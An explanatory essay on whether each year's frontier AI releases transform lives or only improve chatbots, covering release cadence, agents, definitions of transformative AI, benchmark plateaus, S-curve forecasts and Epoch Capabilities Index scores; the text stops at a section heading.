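# Will Each Year's New AI Models Change Lives, or Only Improve Chatbots a Little?

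## Models, releases and the two predictions

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build large artificial intelligence (AI) models and release new ones several times a year. Most people encounter these models through chatbots, the best known being OpenAI's ChatGPT. Some observers expect each year's models to make chatbots somewhat better but change most people's lives little. Others expect the gains to add up, and expect AI to move beyond chatbots into software that does whole jobs and machines that act in the physical world.

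A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can draft a letter, fix a program and describe a photograph, whereas older AI systems mostly did one job each. Models stop being frontier models as better ones are released. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the best model in the world for about a year. Ethan Mollick (2026), in *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, counts 180 models that now beat GPT-4 as it was at release, 19 of them small enough to run on a phone.

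### How a new model comes to be better

A model is a neural network, a very large set of connected processing units, each of them simple. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit acts on the next. A training algorithm finds the weights by repeatedly adjusting them in response to examples, so nobody writes the model's abilities in by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

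Training starts with pretraining. The model predicts the next word or piece of a word in a stretch of text, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right continuation more probable. This process repeats across a large part of the text that people have ever put online. Predicting the next line of a chemistry textbook well takes something like a grasp of chemistry, which is roughly why pretraining produces general ability. For years, developers improved models mainly by doing more pretraining, with bigger networks, more data and more computing power.

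After pretraining, the developer uses reinforcement learning to train the model on tasks that a computer or another model can score, such as solving a mathematics problem with a known answer or writing a program that has to pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, and training adjusts its weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This can reward solutions that no person has written down, whereas pretraining mostly teaches a model to continue text the way people would.

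A developer can also improve a model's answers without changing its weights, by letting it work for longer before it answers. Reasoning models do this by writing out their working, sometimes at great length, as they try an approach, drop it and try another. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. More computing time per question usually produces a better answer, and companies charge more for it. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 and the slower, more expensive GPT-5.2 Pro on the same day, and Pro ranks higher on the index of model ability kept by Epoch AI, a research group.

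The remaining source of improvement is the software around the model. A program can send the model a web page, carry out the model's next instruction (such as "click the second link") and send back the result. Software can also give the model a search engine, access to files and a place to run code, so a model that makes mistakes in long division can write code to do the calculation correctly.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025, gains have come increasingly from post-training (techniques applied after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning) and from extra computing at the time of use, and less from model size alone. Even if one of these sources of improvement runs out, next year's models could still get better through the others.

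A model's weights stay fixed once training ends, and it does not ordinarily learn from its conversations with people. Improvement therefore tends to reach the public in steps, when a developer releases a new model by making it available. An announcement is weak evidence of what anyone can use, because the release may come later or in stages. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by Google's Kavukcuoglu (2026), announced the model of that name on September 30 as "rolling out soon", but developers, businesses and the public got access only on October 13, with Kavukcuoglu's second post under the same title (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*.

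### Chatbots, agents and physical systems

People use AI models through products, and several products can use the same model. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) lists three that included GPT-6.2 Astra on the day of its release: ChatGPT Work, the programming tool Codex, and an interface through which other companies' software can call the model. Gemini 4 Argon is used in Google Search and the Gemini app, and a version of it does the reasoning for robots, according to Newsroom America's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, Genie 4 World Model* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products with the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organizations have to apply for Mythos. A disappointing chatbot therefore doesn't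 prove that the model behind it is disappointing, and a person may depend on a frontier model without typing anything to it.

The most important difference here is how much of the work the product leaves to the person. One example is arranging a long weekend in Lisbon for two on a fixed budget.

With a chatbot, the traveller types the request and the model replies with an itinerary, a few neighbourhoods to stay in and perhaps some flights. The traveller then opens the airline's site, finds that the cheap fare has gone, asks the chatbot for another idea, compares hotels, enters two passport numbers and pays.

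The traveller gives an agent the goal, the budget, and access to a web browser, a calendar and a payment card. The agent searches for flights, finds that the Friday departure clashes with a meeting, tries Saturday, adds up the total, fills in the forms and asks before it pays. It then opens the confirmation and checks the names and dates. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, defines an agent as a language model "that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The loop is important because the agent uses each result in its next step, and it takes most steps without the person's involvement.

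Software can book a trip, and physical systems take over after that. A driverless car picks up the couple and drives them to the airport. A capable household robot, if they owned one, would have packed the suitcase.

Mistakes do more harm as AI moves from chatbots to agents to driverless cars. A bad suggestion from a chatbot wastes a few minutes. A wrong click by an agent can lose the user a non-refundable fare, and a driverless car's mistake can kill somebody. So a model that is good enough for a chatbot may be far from good enough for a car.

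The categories overlap, since many products now answer a simple question like a chatbot and take on a long job like an agent, but the two are used differently. In October 2026, Mollick needed charts for a book launch and gave an agent a couple of sentences of suggestions. The agent started other agents to do the research and drawing, and it also caught a mistake in Mollick's arithmetic. In the chatbot years, Mollick would have had to guide the model through each step in a chat window, and work that took minutes would have taken hours. This is one enthusiast's anecdote, but it shows what changes when the person no longer has to work through each step.

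### From annual flagships to monthly ones

OpenAI took 33 months to go from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and nearly 29 to go from GPT-4 to GPT-5. GPT-6 Astra followed 13 months later. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI released a string of decimal-numbered models, several of which were the best in the world when they came out. The list below is a selection of releases. The dates from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 come from Epoch AI, and "record" means the highest score up to then on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) into one number.

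| Release | Model | Why it is on the list |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | Software developers could build on it; there was no public chatbot |
| November 30, 2022 | ChatGPT, with GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | Made the chatbot a mass product |
| March 14, 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Held the record for almost a year |
| February 29, 2024 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | Edged past GPT-4 |
| September 12, 2024 | o1-preview and o1-mini (OpenAI) | First reasoning models |
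| August 7, 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Record |
| November 18, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | Record |
| December 11, 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | Record, in its Pro version |
| February 5, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | Record |
| March 5, 2026 | GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | Record, in its Pro version |
| April 23, 2026 | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Record, in its Pro version |
| June 9, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Record |
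| September 3, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Operates ordinary desktop software and websites |
| October 13, 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Serves Search, the Gemini app and robots |
| November 9, 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Faster and cheaper than Fable 5.1 |
| November 10, 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Google's strongest model, by its own account |
| November 17, 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (OpenAI) | Better results at lower cost |

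By Epoch's figures, no model passed GPT-4 for 352 days. Between August 2025 and June 2026, eight models (counting GPT-5 Pro) set a record, about one every six weeks rather than one a year.

The pace is not steady either. Twelve of the models in Epoch's table came out in July 2026, and none beat the record Claude Fable 5 set in June. In August, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the frontier looked "sort of paused", and pointed to, among other things, a White House plan to vet the most advanced models before wide release. Two weeks later, Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all released models within three days. The Chinese technology site IT之家 retold a CNBC story about that week in *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026). The article quotes the head of an AI start-up on "model fatigue" among business customers, who have to keep comparing prices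 and abilities to avoid falling behind.

Some customers switch to new models quickly. Vercel, which hosts software for web developers, found that a model's use has a half-life of six weeks and that most AI traffic on its platform goes to models less than two months old (Cawley, 2026, *Teams are moving to new models*). These customers are software teams, which can sometimes change models by editing one line of a settings file, so their behavior tells us little about other users.

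The gaps between releases have also shortened partly because companies package their improvements differently, so shorter gaps don't by themselves show faster progress. Segreto points out in *The Release Clock* that companies used to save their improvements for one big yearly model and now ship them in small upgrades, a switch they can make only once. GPT-5 Pro scored only 0.3 points higher than GPT-5 on Epoch's index, while the total gain from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 was more than 12 points. Someone who changes models at every release will therefore get a quite different impression of the technology from someone who comes back after a year. It is sensible to judge a year's releases together as well as one by one.

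### The two predictions

One prediction, the small-steps prediction, is that no year's releases will be life-changing for most people. The better version is that the models are improving but the improvement doesn't reach very far into ordinary life. A weaker version is that the models have stopped improving, which is hard to maintain given the list above.

There are decent arguments that each year's new models will only improve chatbots a little. A chatbot already answers most of what most people ask of it, so added ability goes largely unnoticed. A typical release offers a moderate gain and a lower price. OpenAI's main claim for GPT-6.2 Astra was that it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. Early testers still complained of unproductive loops and confusing responses, as Keverenge (2026) noted in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2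 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*. Axios' *2026 is AI's "show me the money" year* (2026) also quotes the software executive Aaron Levie: "A jump in model capability does not instantly mean that task gets automated". Levie reasons that AI suits programming unusually well because the work is text and programmers get quick feedback on it, whereas other office work is "10 times messier" and somebody still has to build the software that fits a model into it.

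Cal Newport takes a harder line in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* Newport accepts that the tools help with programming, searching and making sense of large amounts of text, but says this is very different from AI that beats people at almost all intellectual tasks, and advises readers to focus on things that matter more in their lives. The claim about ability has held up less well than the advice. By Mollick's account, AI went from terrible to superhuman at solving mathematics problems in thirty months, though it is still quite a bad writer of anything long. Someone who argues that new models bring only small improvements has a stronger case if they accept the progress in mathematics and ask whose life it changed.

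The rival forecast, the breakout prediction, is that AI will move beyond the chatbot to agents and physical systems, and that the gains of successive releases will then show up as work that people no longer do. On this view, progress has been hard to see in chatbots because a person must still carry out every step, so a better model only gives better advice and the person's time remains the limit. Once a model can finish a task unsupervised, a modest further gain in ability may make a whole category of work worth delegating. Small improvements can therefore add up to a sudden change in use, because advice can become more useful gradually, while people delegate a task only once the model does it well enough.

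OpenAI made the boldest public case for this with GPT-6 Astra. In *Welcome to the AGI era*, Carl Franzen (2026) describes a model that works across browsers, spreadsheets, websites and desktop programs much as a person would, and reports OpenAI's pitch that users need never click a mouse or type again unless they want to. OpenAI said the model likely marks the onset of artificial general intelligence, which its charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Because OpenAI sells the model, this is better evidence of what the breakout prediction claims than of whether it is true. In the strongest version of the prediction, the models that now operate spreadsheets will also guide robots and vehicles, and so affect people who have never opened a chatbot.

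Both forecasts could come true, because one is about how much lives change and the other is about what form AI takes. Agents could become common in offices while most people's days stay roughly the same. Willison, who had predicted that agents would not happen, later claimed to have been half right. He said that an assistant that does anything one asks had not appeared, but that models that can work through many steps had, and that they were "extraordinarily useful". The answer may also differ from person to person. A programmer who now hands whole projects to an agent might accurately say that the year's releases changed their life, while a retired teacher who asks a chatbot about recipes might accurately say that they did not.

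## What would count as transformative, incremental or a plateau

The programmer and the retired teacher can both be right, because each is describing one life. Much of the argument about AI's yearly progress is similar. One side points to an office full of AI agents, the other points to an ordinary day on which nothing has changed, and both use the word "transformative" as if it referred to only one scale of change.

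A transformative change is large and lasting. Calling new AI models transformative means little unless the speaker says whether they change a person's daily life, the economy, or civilization as a whole. People often treat evidence about one of these as if it settled the question for another.

### Three scales of transformation

AI transforms a person's daily life if it makes a large and lasting difference to how they spend their time, earn their living or stay healthy. One test is to imagine losing it. If the chatbot closed tomorrow, the retired teacher would go back to cookbooks and lose perhaps a few minutes a week, while the programmer might be unable to do the job as the employer now defines it. AI can also transform the life of someone who never uses it, such as a translator whose clients all switch to a machine. The small-steps prediction is about most people, so to refute it in any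 country, AI would have to make a large difference to more than half of the adults there, not just to a few thousand enthusiastic programmers.

For the economy, the usual measures are growth, jobs and productivity. The most informative is probably total factor productivity, which is roughly how efficiently an economy turns labor and capital into output. *AI and the Economy* (2026) describes its growth as the part of a rise in output that extra labor and capital can't explain. This matters for AI because building it takes so much capital. Building a data center adds to a country's output whether or not it later helps anyone work better. Total factor productivity rises only if AI helps people produce more from the same labor and capital. An investment boom could therefore lift the growth figures for years without changing the economy very much.

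Economists differ widely in what they expect from AI. Daron Acemoglu estimates fairly small productivity gains in the near term and warns that cutting costs isn't the same as making people better off, according to *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026). *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses "transformative AI" for machines that do every economically valuable task better than people, unaided. Output could then grow by 20 to 30 percent a year, about ten times the historical pace. At 25 percent a year, an economy doubles in about three years, compared with 35 years at 2 percent. A sensible bar for a transformed economy is much lower. Productivity growth would have to be clearly above its normal range, across most industries, for longer than a boom lasts.

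The economic evidence is hard to interpret because any gains from AI may take years to appear. Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues have described a "productivity J-curve", in which firms first spend heavily on reorganizing their work, an investment that mostly isn't captured in the statistics, and measurable gains arrive later. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, noted in May that three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, economic growth was average and unemployment was under 5 percent. This is good evidence that AI had not transformed the economy by then, but much weaker evidence that it won't do so later.

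The technical term "transformative AI" belongs to the largest scale, civilization. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used it for AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Because this leaves a lot to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition, which AI meets if it fits any one of these descriptions:

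- AI systems can do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI systems can perform, unaided and for about what human workers would cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- A technology that is itself AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of such a transition.

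Most readers thought the idea meant something far smaller. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that published Karnofsky's post, later explained that readers tended to associate it with the "4th industrial revolution" that commentators often announce. To show the scale it meant, the organization charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history. The Industrial Revolution changed them much more than the Black Death or the two world wars did.

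Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, thought Karnofsky's definition and three others were somewhat ambiguous, and proposed three levels instead. Every level requires "practically irreversible change", which no group could undo even if it had the will, the knowledge and the resources. Narrowly transformative AI could bring such change mainly to one domain, as nuclear weapons did to warfare. Transformative AI could bring it to most important aspects of life and society, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. A key sign would be a pervasive rise in productivity. Radically transformative AI could also change the measures of human progress, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

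AI that mattered as much as electricity would be transformative by Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definition but would probably fall short of Karnofsky's. People who quote either definition when arguing about chatbots rarely mention this difference.

Both definitions also depend partly on what AI could do. A system able to do most of the world's 2016 jobs would meet Karnofsky's detailed definition even if no employer had bought it. AI still fell short of that in May 2026, when Thompson quoted the AI researcher François Chollet as finding no job from 2022 that AI could do from end to end. But even a system that met the definition would not disprove the small-steps prediction until employers used it, because that prediction is about AI's effects.

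### What small steps add up to

A release is incremental if its gain over the previous best model is small, but many incremental releases can add up to a large gain. Suppose each release scores 5 percent higher than the last on some measure, and eight come out each year. After one year, the newest model scores about 1.48 times (1.05^8) as much as the model at the start. After five years and forty releases, it scores about seven times as much, although no single release accounts for the increase.

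Forty incremental releases could also add up to very little. If the first gain is 5 percent and each later gain is half the size of the one before, the total never gets much past 10 percent. Both sequences start with the same 5 percent gain, so knowing that a new model is only slightly better doesn't help us work out which sequence we are in.

If a company shipped the same eight improvements as one yearly model, reviewers would call the 48 percent gain a leap. This arithmetic makes progress look a little better than it is, because there is no unit of general capability by which one model could be seven times as good as another. The arithmetic works for things we can count, such as errors per hundred answers.

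The smartphone is a precedent. Apple's first iPhone, in 2007, had no app store, GPS or video recording. The 2008 model added the app store and GPS, the 2009 model recorded video, and the 2010 model had a front camera. Faster 4G data came in 2012 and a fingerprint reader in 2013. Someone with one year's phone could usually skip the next without missing much. Yet by 2017 people were using their phones to find their way around, do their banking, call taxis and take nearly all their photographs. Much of this change came from app developers, better networks and widespread ownership, rather than from the phone itself.

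The smartphone precedent supports the breakout prediction more than the small-steps prediction, but by less than people assume. It shows that daily life can change a great deal over a decade even when it changes little in almost any single year. But after 2017, phones kept getting faster chips and better cameras, and daily life changed much less in response. Few products have changed daily habits as much as the smartphone, yet American productivity grew more slowly in the decade after 2007 than in the decade before. AI could easily do the reverse and raise firms' output without changing how people spend their evenings.

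### Four different plateaus

A plateau occurs when improvement on a stated measure slows to almost nothing and stays that slow. People use the word for at least four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

A plateau in ability would mean that, on any fair test, new models can do almost nothing their predecessors couldn't. A quiet period like the one after GPT-4 isn't enough to count as a plateau.

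Benchmark scores can also level off because a test has a maximum score. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 tests of language models. They call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the highest score the test seems to allow. They call it stagnation when the scores bunch together lower down, in which case a new kind of model may later score higher than the rest.

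To measure the bunching, Akhtar and colleagues divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error, a measure of how much the gap could vary by chance. If the result is R, their index is e^(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to the error. They estimate the error cautiously, treating a test of 400 questions as if it had only 20. On such a test, scores of 60 percent for the leader and 30 percent for the fifth model give an index of about 0.02. Scores of 95 and 93 percent give 0.93, which means the order of the top five is mostly luck. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more. Larger tests showed less bunching. Keeping the questions secret didn't seem to reduce it, although only four of the tests were private.

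A saturated benchmark may mean that models have mastered the task, or only that the test can no longer distinguish between them. Neither means that ability has plateaued. The index can't separate the two cases by itself, because it uses the best score so far as an estimate of the highest possible score. Scores can also stall well below 100 percent because the test is flawed. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that some tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, had automatic checks that rejected working solutions.

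Usefulness to ordinary users can level off while models keep getting more capable. Someone who uses a chatbot to make their emails more polite has had a good enough model for some time, and one that can do research mathematics won't do that job any better. The small-steps prediction depends on this kind of plateau, and benchmarks are nearly useless for detecting it. Better evidence would be a blind trial in which people used this year's model and last year's on their own tasks and couldn't tell them apart.

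Investment levels off when companies stop increasing what they spend on chips, data centers and research. AI's abilities could still improve for a while afterwards through cheaper methods, or stall while spending was still rising. A crash in investment wouldn't settle much either. Thompson, summarizing Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's argument that AI is a "normal technology", lists bubbles among the things new technologies normally produce. Trains kept running after the railroad bubbles burst.

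### Why early data cannot tell an exponential from an S-curve

Even with one agreed measure and good data, it is hard to tell growth that will continue from growth that is about to flatten. An exponential curve rises by the same proportion in every period. An S-curve looks almost the same at first, then slows as it nears a ceiling. Take one score that starts at 1 and doubles every period, and another that follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000, given by 1,000 / (1 + 999/2^t), where t is the number of periods:

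| Period | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 |
| 6 | 64 | 60.2 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 |

After six periods, both scores have risen about sixtyfold and differ by only 6 percent, which is less than the error in most measurements of AI ability. By period 12, one is five times the other. If the ceiling were a million instead of a thousand, the scores would diverge about ten periods later, and the early numbers would look the same. So even someone certain that growth must stop can't tell from the early data where it will stop.

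The same thing has happened with real measurements. METR, a research group, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in a human expert's working time) at which the model succeeds half the time. METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) extends that trend to 2030, with the horizon more than tripling every year. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-curve to METR's figures for 15 leading models. The curve fits well and puts the inflection point, where growth stops speeding up, at June 6, 2025, eight months before the paper came out.

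Ge and colleagues also tried a model in which overall ability is a base model's ability multiplied by a boost from reasoning, and each part follows its own S-curve. They estimate that base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. They prove that a product of staggered S-curves can grow roughly exponentially while each new technology takes over from one that is slowing, and that it flattens once the last has passed its inflection point. Their two-part forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026, then quickly diverges from it.

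This is a weak prediction of a plateau, and Ge and colleagues present it only as a plausible alternative. They had few data points, used more parameters than METR, and judged their curves on the same data they had used to fit them. They also fitted their simple S-curve by minimizing errors in the horizon itself, while METR used its logarithm, so the few newest models largely determine where the curve bends. But they are right that the question is whether something as valuable as reasoning comes along next. If it does, growth will continue, but nobody can tell from a curve through past scores whether it will. Measurements from after July 2026 are more useful for answering this than further argument about the earlier ones.

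### The Riemann hypothesis and the billion-user chatbot

AI's results in mathematics in 2026 are somewhat hard to classify under these definitions. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, discovered while working with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis was 167 years old, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field. It implies that the distribution of prime numbers stays close to the pattern mathematicians expect.

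Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent programs had checked the proof itself. No version is practical for a person to read, since Alpöge's attempt at one ran past 250,000 pages.

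In September, OpenAI had released a solution to another famous problem, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe flowing fluids. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger solution, as Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. OpenAI also published 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt, according to a news roundup by Torres (2026), *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

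Romero (2026) literally means the title of *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) says the proof arguably won't change many people's lives. They disagree less than it seems, because Romero is mostly describing a leap in AI's ability and Yates is describing daily life.

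The proof of the Riemann hypothesis clearly refutes a plateau in AI's ability, at least in mathematics. Most people's daily lives didn't change, but mathematicians' did. Yates points to hundreds of theorems that assumed the hypothesis and are now proven, and suggests that producing proofs may stop being the bottleneck in mathematicians' work. That makes AI mathematics a good candidate for Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's narrowly transformative level, because it affects one domain and the change there can't be reversed.

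The proof had no visible effect on the economy, and there was no reason to expect one within weeks. Whether it points to a change on the scale of civilization is harder to judge. Karnofsky's description of AI as a scientist requires it to work unaided, but Alpöge, an expert, spent months guiding Claude. The 377 results come closer to meeting that requirement. But the description also requires a technology that people later credit with a transition on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and it could take decades to find out. Yates compares the proof to understanding the structure of the atom before anyone had built a nuclear power station.

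Some people wondered whether the proof was the beginning of superintelligence, according to Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026). That is a large conclusion to draw from one field, especially one where results are unusually easy to check. Mathematicians can have a computer check 17 million lines overnight using Lean, but a manager has no similar tool for judging whether an agent handled a difficult customer well.

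A very popular product presents the opposite difficulty. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users and saves each of them five minutes a week. That is 83 million hours in total, or the working week of about two million people. But each user gains only five of the week's 10,080 minutes and would probably struggle to say what had changed. Two million workers are also less than a tenth of one percent of the world's workforce, so the effect on the economy would barely be noticeable either.

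But the average could hide large gains for a few people. The total would be the same if ten million of those users each saved more than eight hours a week and the rest saved nothing. Those ten million would each gain a full working day a week, which is a large change in anyone's life, while the small-steps prediction would still be right about the other 99 percent. The number of users can't show whether the gains are spread evenly or concentrated like this, so someone has to measure how the time saved varies from person to person.

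### Evidence for and against each prediction

Since both predictions can come true together, an observation that supports one doesn't automatically count against the other.

| Scale | Prediction | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily life | Small steps | After several more years of releases, most adults work, travel and run their homes much as before, and few notice if their chatbot goes back to last year's model | More than half of adults have handed over a regular part of their week, such as driving or paperwork, and would find it very hard to take back |
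| Daily life | Breakout | People stop doing whole tasks themselves, including people who never open a chatbot | Agents and household robots are cheap and widely available, and most buyers give up on them or use them for a few minutes a week |
| Economy | Small steps | AI use spreads to most firms while productivity growth stays in its usual range | Total factor productivity grows well above its usual range for years, in most industries |
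| Economy | Breakout | Firms that delegate work to agents produce more per worker, and rival firms have to copy them | Spending on data centers lifts growth, but productivity doesn't move even after firms have had years to reorganize |
| Civilization | Small steps | Incomes, life expectancy and energy use stay on their existing trends for decades | Economic growth reaches several times its historical pace and stays there |
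| Civilization | Breakout | AI systems, without human scientists, develop technologies that change those trends | AI goes on solving famous problems for many years, and little new technology follows |

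## How fast measured ability has risen

The breakout prediction depends on models continuing to improve, so it matters how fast they have improved so far. No single benchmark can show this for long, because benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. Tests that suited GPT-4 are now too easy to measure this year's models, and GPT-4 would have scored close to zero on most tests that are hard enough. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon both cover a longer period.

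### From many benchmarks to one number

The ECI uses item response theory, a method that examiners developed for comparing students who had sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, adapts it to put the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on a single scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the current formula for the score a model should get on a benchmark:

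expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, or ECI, and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. When C equals D, the expected score is 50 percent. α is the slope, which exam designers call discrimination. The higher it is, the faster scores rise as models pass the benchmark's difficulty.

Epoch illustrates this with WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning programs, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4. The top three rows below are Epoch's, and the other two come from applying the same formula to stronger models.

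| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 162.5 | 80% | 97% |
| 174 | 91% | 99.8% |

A rise from 140 to 150 takes a model from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI. A slightly larger rise, from 162.5 to 174, adds less than three percentage points, because scores are already close to the maximum. Someone who followed only that benchmark would think progress had stopped. WeirdML's gentler slope makes it worse at distinguishing two similar models, but it stays useful over a wider range.

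Epoch's software estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together, using only a table of which model scored what. Suppose GPT-4 took only an old test, the newest model took only a new one, and a model released between them took both. The middle model's two scores help the software estimate how much harder the new test is, which links the newest model to GPT-4 even though they have no test in common. With well over a hundred models, there are many such links. The software doesn't use release dates, so the method has no built-in tendency for scores to rise over time.

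Benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or units. Adding 1,000 to every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty would leave all the expected scores unchanged, and so would doubling both and halving the slopes. Epoch therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and measures everything else against them. Because the zero point is arbitrary, GPT-5's 15 percent higher score doesn't mean it is 15 percent more capable.

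A point on the ECI has a consistent meaning within the formula. Ten extra points multiply the ratio of marks won to marks lost by about 8 on ARC-AGI and by about 2.2 on WeirdML, wherever the model started. Epoch AI therefore holds that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The forum post *General capability* objects that the size of a point depends on modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ, where going from 115 to 130 may not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. This objection seems partly right, and it makes the ECI safer for ranking models than for calculating exactly how much faster they improved in one year than in another.

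Developers can also train their models with particular benchmarks in mind, or publish only flattering results. Epoch runs some tests itself and collects other results from independent leaderboards, which helps with selective reporting but doesn't correct for training aimed at benchmarks. There is some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do more of this training, so those models may be further behind the frontier than their scores suggest.

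### The flat year after GPT-4

On this measure, the best public model hardly improved in the year after GPT-4 came out in March 2023. GPT-4 scored 126.2, and the next model to beat it, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5 almost a year later. That difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in GPT-4's score, which Epoch AI gives a 90 percent range of about 121 to 130. OpenAI's June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 121.9, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 126.0.

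While the record stood still, other developers were catching up with GPT-4. Meta's LLaMA-65B scored 109.7 in February 2023, and by December an open-weight model from the French company Mistral had reached 118.0. Three more records followed by the end of June 2024, although anyone watching only the record in February could reasonably have concluded that progress had stalled. In September, o1-mini, one of the first two reasoning models, scored 136.6, which was 6.6 points above the previous best.

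Epoch fits separate straight lines to the record-setting reasoning and non-reasoning models. The records rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others.

Comparing 14 points a year with 6 slightly overstates the reasoning models' advantage, because the slower rate averages the flat year with a much better one. The best non-reasoning models gained 11 points between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025, so progress had picked up even without the new technique. But the 14-point rate doesn't depend on the initial jump. The record rose by 19.8 points from o1 in December 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 13 points a year.

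### Seven small steps

The ten months before June 2026 contain most of the recent records. All the scores below come from Epoch's data of September 1, 2026.

| Model | Release | ECI | Gain over previous record | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.00 | | None (fixed at 150) |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.29 | 0.29 | 148.9–152.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.06 | 2.77 | 151.3–155.1 |
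| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.07 | 2.01 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.22 | 1.15 | 153.7–159.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.55 | 2.33 | 156.1–161.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.71 | 3.16 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.48 | 0.77 | 159.3–165.8 |

The seven steps average 1.8 points. Each new model's range overlaps with its predecessor's, so it would often have been hard to tell from a single release whether anything had improved. The improvement over all seven steps is clear, because the range for Claude Fable 5 starts more than nine points above GPT-5.

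Epoch's ranges have also widened, from 2.8 points for o1 to 6.4 for Claude Fable 5. This is partly because Fable 5 is farther from the two models used to set the scale. Saturated benchmarks probably contribute too.

### The record of 174

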